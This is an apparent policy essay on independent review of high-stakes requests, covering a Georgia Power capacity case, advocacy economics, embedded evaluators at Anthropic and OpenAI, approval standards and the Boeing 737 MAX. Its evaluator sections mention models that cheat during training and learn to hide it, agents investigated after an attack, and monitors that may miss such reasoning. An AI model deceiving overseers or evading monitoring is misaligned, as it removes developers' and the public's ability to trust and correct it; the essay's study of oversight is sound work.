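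The company's plan of January 2022 included no significant growth from data centres, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity*. By February 2025 the company expected winter peak demand to rise 9,354 MW by 2031–32, from 16,236 MW to 25,590 MW. It would own 15 of the 26 projects, with about 71% of the capacity. Since a regulated utility earns a return on what it builds, it has some of the same reasons as Niskanen's bureau to want too much.

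Outsiders had some control over the choice of projects. The commission's staff and an independent evaluator oversaw a competition that attracted 54 proposals and produced most of the list. But the competition could only find good ways to supply 10 gigawatts, not establish whether Georgia needed that much.

#### Counting contracts

The commission has a separate group of staff who argue for the public interest. In November 2025, one of its finance directors and two outside consultants set out their own analysis in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits* (Newsome, Hayet and Wellborn, 2025). They reported that large customers were arriving more slowly than the company had forecast. They re-ranked the projects using different assumptions and recommended certifying only 3,125 MW, enough to serve customers who had signed contracts.

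| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Georgia Power | 9,886 MW |
| Commission staff, first choice | 3,125 MW now, and up to 4,298 MW more if new customers signed contracts |
| Commission staff, higher forecast | 5,091 MW |
| Sierra Club and Southern Alliance for Clean Energy | Batteries and solar for customers with signed contracts, and none of the new gas plants |
| Georgia Interfaith Power & Light and Southface | The staff's first choice, with a corrected forecast |

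In a recommendation filed with the Georgia Public Service Commission, staff described all the load forecasts in the docket as speculative and didn't claim to predict data centre demand any better themselves. They used signed contracts as the test because a reviewer can count them. The conditional approvals would have let the company build more as soon as it had that evidence, much like approving a training run in stages.

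They also calculated that Georgia Power would need an extra $3.4 billion a year from customers to pay for the projects. That is about $20 a month for a typical household if the cost is spread over all the electricity the company expected to supply in 2031, including the forecast growth. If the new customers never came, existing customers would have to pay more, and staff warned that this could harm them significantly. Over the projects' lifetimes, customers would pay about $50 billion to $60 billion for a $20 billion investment.

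#### The settlement

On 10 December, the day the final hearing began, staff and Georgia Power announced a settlement. The company would get everything it had asked for. In return, according to Georgia Power's *Georgia PSC approves plan to deliver savings for electric customers* (2025), the company agreed to set its next rates so that revenue from large customers would benefit other customers by at least $556 million a year, or about $102 for a typical household. If that revenue fell short between 2029 and 2031, the company would have to cover the shortfall. Staff also got rid of a proposal that would have let Georgia Power use savings on one project to hide overruns on another.

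The commissioners unanimously approved the settlement on 19 December without any of the changes that the outside groups had proposed. Tomich (2025) notes in *PSC approves huge electricity addition for utility Georgia Power* that Democrats who had defeated Republican commissioners in November were about to take office. The chairman had refused two environmental groups' request to delay the vote until January, although the legal deadline was 16 March.

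Staff's analysis therefore changed who would bear the risk for the first few years, but not how much Georgia Power could build. The guarantee was a gain, since the company hadn't originally offered it, but it lasts only until the end of 2031. The largest gas plants, due to open in late 2029 and 2030, have an expected life of 45 years, and the guarantee won't help if data centres arrive and then leave in 2035. The Cobb County Courier's *Georgia regulators approve massive power grid expansion to serve data centers* reports that a lawyer for the outside groups still preferred the staff's original plan of waiting for contracts, and reminded commissioners that similar promises about the Plant Vogtle nuclear expansion had fallen short.

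It is too early to know whose forecast was better. After the vote, Georgia Power's chief executive said the company had filed contracts for three gigawatts of new demand that year, according to Lake Oconee News' *Georgia Power wins approval for massive expansion*. Plants take years to build, so if the remaining customers sign up, waiting for them could have left the state short of power. The staff's plan reduced the risk of building too much but increased the risk of a shortage.

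### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

Georgia's commissioners heard from people with an obvious interest in the outcome. Two economic theories explain when this can be a better way to find out the truth than relying on one neutral expert.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered an unsophisticated decision-maker who takes evidence at face value. Suppose a developer has run four safety tests and got two good results and two bad ones. If it reports only the good ones, the decision-maker approves the request. But if an opponent who wants a refusal has the same results, it will report the bad ones, and the decision-maker will see all four. Competition between the two sides substitutes for scepticism, which matters because the receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment weren't sceptical enough.

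In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked who will make the effort to find evidence. In their model, nobody can observe how hard an investigator works, so the investigator's reward has to depend on the decision.

Suppose one search looks for evidence for a change and another looks for evidence for a change in the opposite direction. Each search costs 5 and succeeds 40% of the time. The decision-maker departs from the status quo only if all the evidence points one way. An investigator who makes one search has a 40% chance of causing a change. Making both searches raises that chance only to 48%, because the findings cancel out if both succeed. If the investigator earns a reward whenever there is a change, the reward must be at least 62.5 to make the second search worthwhile, so the expected payment is at least 30.

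Two advocates each search for one side and earn a reward only when that side wins. Each wins 24% of the time, so a reward of about 21 is enough and the expected bill is only 10. The advocates are biased, but they get both searches done for a third of the price. If a lone investigator could hide evidence, it could also find evidence on both sides, suppress half of it and still collect the reward.

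The result depends on how the investigator is paid. If someone can check the work directly and pay a flat fee for doing it well, a neutral investigator no longer has a reason to stop halfway. In AI review, that might mean paying for a complete set of tests whatever the results. This approach would be harder to apply to an open-ended search for flaws, because an observer can't easily tell a careful search that found nothing from a lazy one.

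#### When opposition fails

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the opponent has the same information as the requester. In Georgia, the company treated its revenue forecasts as trade secrets. Staff saw confidential figures, but some of the outside groups didn't, and on 17 December they asked for access. On 19 December the chairman agreed to hold a hearing on whether they should get it, but the commissioners voted on the settlement later that day, so any access would come too late to affect the decision. An opponent who hasn't seen the figures can criticise the reasoning but can't reveal an unfavourable result.

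If both sides rely on the same faulty data, they may both be wrong, however much they disagree. Disagreement about models would not have uncovered Bank of America's $4 billion error, for example.

A fact can also stay hidden because revealing it would help neither side. Suppose only two AI developers have the expertise to criticise each other's requests. Each has a reason to report faults in the other's model. But if both rely on the same kind of monitoring and one discovers that it doesn't work, reporting this would damage its own request too. A group that gains from blocking both requests would have a reason to look for that fault, but it would need access to find it.

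An opponent can also settle with the company. Georgia's staff were the best-informed opponent of the full request, but once they signed the agreement, they defended it at the hearing. The settlement may well have been the best deal available. However, the commissioners then had to rely on less-informed outside groups for the argument that the company should build less.

### The conditions that AI review lacks

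| Condition | Weapons | Large banks | Georgia Power | AI developers in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule requires a review before the decision | Yes | Yes, for payouts above the limits | Yes | No |
| The reviewer can demand data | Yes, including from contractors | Yes | Staff can; outside groups only partly | Only by agreement |
| The decision-maker is outside the requester | Outside the service but inside the Pentagon | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
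| The reviewer has past cases to compare | About 850 programmes | Decades of loan losses | Earlier forecasts and signed contracts | Very few |

Congress could create the first three conditions for AI by law, much as it did for weapons and banks, but they wouldn't guarantee much by themselves. All three were present in Georgia and the company still got its full 10 gigawatts, while the Pentagon often funded the military service's figure over its own estimators' objections. The Fed had the most direct influence because its number changed what a bank was allowed to do, without anyone having to be persuaded first.

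The last condition takes longer to meet. CAPE's analysts can be useful without understanding a new weapon as well as its designers do, because they know how earlier estimates turned out. An AI reviewer would need a similar record of how developers' forecasts for earlier training runs turned out. Developers already have much of this information, but reviewers have seen only parts of it. Older runs may also be a poor guide to new ones if methods change quickly, so an AI reviewer would probably learn less from even a complete record than CAPE learns from forty years of missile programmes.

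## Access, staffing and the right to publish

Most of the records a reviewer would want are on the AI developer's own computers, and a reviewer outside the company has to ask for each one. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its systems, documents or staff. Their terms were quite different, and neither company gave assessors everything they had asked for.

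### What an assessor can learn from inside

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of models. METR's check of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 mostly fitted that description. METR used the model through a remote connection, could read its raw reasoning and received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). Tests like these measure how a finished model behaves when given a task, and can't show what its training rewarded or what it did when OpenAI's staff used it.

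Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that tests of the final model aren't enough to assess that danger. It wants outsiders to examine the training run as well, including earlier checkpoints, the rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. If a model cheats openly halfway through training and the developer penalises the cheating it catches, the final model may have stopped cheating or learned to hide it, and testing might not reveal which. An assessor with the checkpoints and training records at least knows that the model cheated and can investigate whether it stopped.

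A reviewer who works inside the developer also depends less on its answers. METR learned about the failed scans of Anthropic's training environments only because Anthropic told it, but an assessor with access to the scan's logs could have found the failures without being told. Inside access also reduces the problem of silence that Dye describes, because an assessor who can see which tests a developer ran doesn't have to guess whether it withheld a bad result or never ran the test.

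Reviewers can learn things from talking to a developer's employees that they can't learn from documents. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees "help you find your blind spots". An engineer may mention a problem that wasn't on an outsider's list of questions.

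The drawback is that the developer grants this access and can take it away. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". After METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting their report. They stood by their findings. The worry was about more than their own interests, because if OpenAI had regretted letting them in, perhaps nobody from outside would have seen the next incident. But reviewers with a right to access wouldn't have had to weigh that risk when writing their report.

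### The terms on offer

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact their work. Those in the top tier also get employee-level access.

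On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR was in the top tier, with six people working in Anthropic's offices and on its hardware. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture.

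OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Besides METR and Apollo, it chose Transluce, which will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal computations. The table combines the terms thezvi quotes with details from the news reports.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
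|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Systems and documents | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one large training run | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety case documents | Internal models and systems, to study training runs |
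| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Unclear | Staff on an approved list; OpenAI joins in for others | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Unclear |
| Headcount | 6 | Unclear | 6 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Duration | No end date announced | Unclear for the first phase | 4 months | 6 weeks, then perhaps 8 more in early 2027 | Unclear |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | Two reports; redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Nothing public about models used only internally | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

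Apollo has the most clearly defined job. It will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case for a training run would need most of these claims, which are similar to what METR asked Anthropic about in 2025.

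Apollo also accepted an unusual restriction on publishing what staff tell it. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is a reasonable way to keep rumours out of a public report, but it works badly for things staff know that nobody wrote down, and learning those things is a large part of the reason to talk to staff.

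METR's task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. This may be the run that OpenAI restarted in August without publishing its evidence. If so, outsiders could examine some of that evidence, but at least eleven weeks after the decision to restart. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

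### The dispute over "employee-like access"

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators employee-level access. His critics think the November agreements fall well short of this. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. According to Von Arx, only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property.

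The scope is a more serious limit than the missing Slack account. thezvi points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. METR asked to analyse internal incidents and got a single training run instead. An assessor could study one run thoroughly and still miss a company-wide habit of ignoring alerts.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni recalled that during his last week he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was happening at all, given Altman's promise. Former employees in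 a dispute with the company aren't neutral witnesses, but the published terms largely support them on this point.

Their dismissals also make the rule on staff contact more worrying. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with doubts about a training run therefore can't raise them privately with Apollo, and may hesitate to raise them at all.

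OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the access would let assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

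OpenAI has a fair case that the agreements are useful. Most outside reviewers have lacked training records and unreleased checkpoints, and a four-month project with a clear question may well produce more than a vague right of access. But OpenAI's reply doesn't show that the access is employee-like, because employees don't need permission to talk to one another. The company also linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September, and thezvi reads the company's silence about Altman's earlier and stronger pledge as a sign of retreat. The accord includes independent evaluation among its four measures but doesn't specify how to carry it out, so OpenAI could meet that measure with almost any terms.

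### From a veto to narrow redactions

In spring 2026 Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review of its risk report, and METR could tell readers if it had done so. Because the two organizations were still piloting the process, Anthropic could also block publication entirely. It let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed a veto. METR wrote that it aimed to stop agreeing to such vetoes and accept only redactions.

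OpenAI's terms that June were at least as restrictive. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. Legal review might reasonably protect trade secrets, but a communications team's job is to protect the company's image. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the Hugging Face report in August. METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed.

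In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently shifted in its talks with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that Reuters' description didn't fit all of its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, though new firms would need its approval at first. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

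METR published a proposal on 14 October that asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. It gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and kept only the right to make narrow redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among the permitted grounds for redaction. METR can describe the kind of information Anthropic removed and object to the removal.

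This was an improvement over the spring. A veto can influence a review even if the developer never uses it, because the reviewer knows while writing that a harsh draft might not be published. But under the new terms, no independent party settles disputes over redactions. If METR objects to one, readers learn of the disagreement but still can't see the passage. It is also too early to say how narrow the redactions will be. Anthropic removed most of METR's strongest evidence from the November assessment, though perhaps because that work had started under older terms.

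Publication rights affect deterrence as much as access does. Suppose a reviewer checks every claim, and working inside the company raises the share of false claims the reviewer detects from 20% to 60%. If the developer can proceed regardless, bad publicity is the only penalty, so the developer faces no penalty for a false claim that the reviewer can't make public. If redactions hide half of the reviewer's findings, the effective detection rate falls to 30%. In the earlier example, where the developer keeps a gain of 100 and the penalty is 300, deterrence requires a rate of one-third. Publishing two-thirds of the findings would raise the rate to 40%, which is enough.

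Private findings are still useful when the developer wants to fix the fault. Goodfire mainly does this kind of work, and engineers may speak more freely to someone helping them debug a training run than to someone writing a public report. But private findings are little help to anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI.

### Too few people for the material

An assessor with complete access and freedom to publish still has to read the evidence. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed that reading it all quickly becomes impossible.

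The investigators' visit to OpenAI was planned for two days but became three visits totaling six days. They pointed out gaps in the data but received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Semafor reports that three people had to handle about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

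If the average transcript held just one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to finish one. The three investigators had 18 person-days on site, enough to read about three of the 1,300 transcripts in full.

They therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. People can guard against wrong answers by reading the original passage behind every important claim. Omissions are much harder to catch because an agent's summary doesn't show what it left out. The only direct check is to have a person read some transcripts in full, which takes 50 hours each. If the analysis agents come from the same developer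 as the agents under investigation, they may also share blind spots.

Longer visits and larger teams help, but reviewers still can't read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's role with that of the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Krell thinks the comparison counts against the company, because large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of practice behind them. His firm sells security services, so he has some interest in calling for more of them, but he is right that such a small team can review only a sample of a lab's work.

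A small team of assessors can find faults but can't give much assurance that there are no others. In March, one METR employee took three weeks to find several new vulnerabilities in part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and a similar exercise at OpenAI took two people the same time. But if ten of a company's internal records reveal a serious problem, an assessor who reads a random 5% of all the records has only about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of them. If three do, the chance is about 14%. Assessors don't choose records at random, and good judgement about where to look improves these odds a great deal.

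Money may not be the main limit on independent review. By August METR had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, but it also had a lot of work that autumn. Between 22 September and 5 November it published a test of a new Claude model, reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report, an assessment of Anthropic's research speed and, with Redwood, the results of the OpenAI monitoring exercise. It then took on another large project at OpenAI. Much of the independent checking of both companies depends on METR, so a mistake in its methods could affect its verdicts on both.

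### What evaluators are asking for

In September a group of researchers published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it at first, and more than 200 had signed by October. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Those three organisations would benefit from better terms, but they also know the most about the existing ones.

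The signatories want evaluators to be independent of the developer, with no ownership or other significant business ties between them and no payment that depends on the findings. Developers should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to disclose their methods, their access and the terms they work under. They should also have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, including one-to-one conversations with staff.

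METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes fairly close to this on access, apart from the model architecture. OpenAI did better on variety, since four organisations started at once, but the staff lists and the lack of Slack access clearly fail the last condition.

The letter demands less on redactions than it appears to. It allows redactions that protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety, provided the process has a time limit. Developers and evaluators have been arguing about intellectual property in particular, and a developer could probably justify most of its redactions on that ground. The signatories' request for prompt, unfiltered contact with the board could matter more. If OpenAI redacted an alarming finding, an assessor with that right could still take it to the committee on which Paul Christiano sits, and its members could question management about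 it.

Assessors have also set rules for themselves. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from work on that company, turns down work that would misrepresent its results, and shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. The last rule leaves fewer colleagues able to see the evidence and catch an assessor's mistakes.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines four assurance levels to show how much readers can trust an audit. They range from a time-limited audit that relies heavily on what the company provides to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's six-week and four-month projects seem to belong near the lowest level. METR's position at Anthropic probably ranks higher, because its staff can look things up for themselves. But its November assessment still depended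 heavily on Anthropic's own researchers, so it was far from able to rule out deception.

Printing the level of review on the front of every assessment would be useful, because "METR reviewed this" could describe six days on site or eleven weeks, and few readers of a headline will know which.

### Secrets, payment and the choice of reviewer

Developers have good reasons to be nervous about giving outside evaluators access. An evaluator who works at two rival companies learns things about each that would be very valuable to the other. Every organisation with sensitive access is another target for hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a group that holds unreleased test results from several developers will attract more capable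 attackers.

Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. An observer would discourage staff from speaking frankly to the team, which would remove one of the main benefits of embedding it. The ban on working for two developers is easier to defend if it applies to individuals. Applied to whole organisations, it would have forced METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR has few obvious replacements. It would also prevent the comparisons between companies that made the bank studies revealing.

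Anthropic's use of company laptops and offices seems a better way to protect secrets, because they can stay on its own systems. Most of the security problem concerns where information is kept and who can copy it, and a developer can control both without controlling an evaluator's conclusions. Redactions are harder to avoid, because a fact such as the amount of compute used for a particular kind of training can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk.

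Payment is the more familiar threat to independence, and METR avoids its most obvious form by taking no money from Anthropic. Goodfire's position is more awkward. thezvi thinks its work for OpenAI looks much like a contractor's, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is a good sign for its independence. But a company that might be for sale has a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer. The Forum's condition doesn't address that incentive because it covers only actual ownership.

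Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's invitation, so a developer can choose a lenient one. Suppose three qualified groups would find 20%, 40% and 60% of the faults in a developer's case. Assigning them at random would find 40% on average, but a developer that wanted an easy review would choose the 20% group every time. Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to have done this so far. Both chose METR, which had already criticised them in public, and thezvi considers all four of OpenAI's assessors good picks. Pressure for an easy review is more likely at renewal, when the developer knows what each group found and what it was willing to publish. A bank can't replace an examiner it finds too strict, so Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners fails on this point, whatever the size of METR's team.

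OpenAI has said that it and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027, with deeper access and with information on how test results affect decisions to release models. Outsiders have almost never seen that information, and Transluce will get it only if OpenAI still wants the second assessment after reading the first.

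## What happens when the answer is missing or unconvincing

The effect of leaving a reviewer's question unanswered depends on the default outcome, which is what happens to the request in the meantime. A drug company that ignores a question from the FDA can't sell its drug in the United States, but an American AI developer can usually carry on with its training run without answering METR. If the default is approval, a developer with an awkward answer does best to delay or withhold it.

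The United States has tried both defaults in regulating new chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical and could start after 90 days unless the agency acted. In 2016 Congress required the EPA to reach a decision on each new chemical before production starts. Missing test data, once a problem only for the agency, can now also delay production. Manufacturers have since complained about the long waits this change causes.

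A deadline can weaken even a strict default. The FDA has target dates for deciding on new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before those dates later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, officials who could have kept asking questions stopped because time was running out.

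### Refusing, delaying and bargaining

A decision-maker who finds an answer unconvincing can refuse the request, delay it, approve part of it, attach conditions or punish a false statement. The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and it is easy to construct numerical examples in which refusal, delay or partial approval is best.

Suppose a new model would benefit the public by 10 units a week for 50 weeks, but has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A six-week delay would allow a test that catches 60% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. The table gives the average result for the public.

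| Harm if the model is dangerous | Release now | Delay and test | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 450 | 407 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 327 | 0 |
| 100,000 | −4,500 | −1,573 | 0 |

In the top row, the benefits lost to delay outweigh the harm the test prevents. In the bottom row, the test misses so many dangerous models that even a pass doesn't justify release. A reviewer who always refuses when in doubt would forgo a gain in the first two rows, and 95 out of every 100 models they blocked would be safe. People who would have benefited from a blocked model rarely find out, so they don't complain, which can make a public regulator too cautious. A developer's own managers are more likely to be too permissive.

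Delay is the most common response so far, and the developer usually imposes it on itself. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. Investors don't seem to have minded much. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Gupta) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement. One day's share price is weak evidence, but a developer that tells a reviewer a short delay would be ruinous should have to support the claim.

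Partial approval, such as approving a training run in stages or letting a developer release a model to only a hundred companies, works only if the developer can stop at the approved limit. By the time a run is three-quarters finished, the developer has spent most of the money and has a strong argument for spending the rest. The reviewer should therefore decide before the run starts what would end it.

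Conditions burden the developer less than a refusal, but someone has to check that the developer keeps them, as the NRC learned at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant after it was promised a dedicated operator. If an approval lapsed automatically when the developer broke a condition or failed to send proof, the work of checking would fall to the developer, which holds the records and would then have a reason to send the proof on time.

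Punishing developers for false answers is the only response that can discourage lying while letting a useful system go ahead. But it works only if the reviewer can detect the lie, and it doesn't address answers that are honest but inadequate.

### How the standard shapes the evidence

An approval standard also affects which requests a reviewer receives and how much testing the developer does first. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator and chooses whether to submit it. The regulator's mistakes depend partly on the firm's choices, so the number of mistakes is a poor measure of the regulator's skill.

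Suppose that half of 100 models are safe, half are dangerous, and each developer knows whether its model is safe. The reviewer approves every safe model and rejects 60% of the dangerous ones. If approval is worth 100 to a developer and applying costs 10, every developer applies. The reviewer then approves 50 safe models and 20 dangerous ones, so 29% of the approved models are dangerous.

If applying costs 50, a developer with a dangerous model that expects to earn 40 from its chance of approval won't apply. The same reviewer, using the same tests, then sees only safe models and approves them all, so an observer might conclude that it is a rubber stamp. But if approval becomes worth 200, developers with dangerous models will apply again, because a 40% chance of 200 is worth 80, which is more than the cost of applying. An advanced AI model may be worth billions to its developer, so the cost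 of applying is unlikely to deter many bad requests.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a requester who pays for research, one step at a time, to persuade an evaluator to approve something. The requester can stop when the evidence is good enough or give up when it looks hopeless. The paper compares what happens depending on which side can commit in advance or decide the outcome.

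Suppose everyone starts 60% confident that a model is safe. Approving a safe model gives the public a benefit of 1 and approving an unsafe one gives it a loss of 3, so the public breaks even at 75% confidence. If the reviewer will approve any model that reaches this threshold, the developer stops testing at 75%. One approved model in four is then unsafe, and the public gains nothing on average from these approvals. The developer has kept the whole benefit of the research, much as the bureau in Niskanen's model does when it makes a package offer.

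The reviewer can do better by committing to a higher standard. Honest evidence can raise or lower the reviewer's confidence, but the average change is zero. If each piece of evidence changes confidence only slightly, the chance of reaching the standard before the developer gives up is therefore (starting confidence − giving-up point) ÷ (standard − giving-up point). The table assumes that a developer gives up sooner when the standard is harder to reach.

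| Standard | Developer gives up at | Chance of approval | Unsafe models approved per 100 | Safe models abandoned per 100 | Public gain per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 73% | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 40% | 40% | 4 | 24 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 55% | 11% | 0.1 | 49 | 0.11 |

Under the 99% standard, the reviewer approves almost no unsafe models, but developers abandon safe models that make up nearly half of all those they might have submitted. They also do less research. The middle standard is best for the public in this case, but that depends entirely on how much harm a mistake does. If the harm from an unsafe approval is 100 instead of 3, the public loses slightly even under the 99% standard.

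Henry and Ottaviani also find that letting the requester decide is best for society when research is expensive enough. An evaluator who doesn't pay for the tests may keep demanding ones that aren't worth their cost. But their calculation adds up the payoffs of the requester and the evaluator, so it supports self-approval by AI developers only if the evaluator's payoff includes the harm to everyone else.

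In practice, the danger for a reviewer is that the developer runs tests until the results look good and then stops. An AI model that fails an early hacking test may pass a later one by luck. The reviewer and developer should agree on the number of tests beforehand, or the reviewer should at least see every result in order. The theoretical model assumes that both the developer and the reviewer see all the research, which isn't true of most AI testing.

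### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the powers that AI reviewers lack. No airline could fly the Boeing 737 MAX until the agency certified it, and the agency could demand whatever information it needed. It certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) examined how the software passed certification, as did the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

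#### Who checked the aircraft

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw it. The unit's employees checked compliance on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The House committee called this "conflicted representation", and the joint review found signs of undue pressure on some of these employees.

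Delegation is hard to avoid, since the FAA couldn't hire enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. But the agency delegated work on MCAS without understanding what the software could do. The joint review team found that Boeing had scattered the details among several documents and never presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete function. The team thought FAA engineers would probably have looked more closely if they had known the details.

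#### The assumptions nobody tested

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and react within four seconds. This was consistent with FAA guidance, so neither Boeing nor the FAA had much reason to question it. Boeing also let MCAS act on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether this left the system vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, but Boeing did not change the design.

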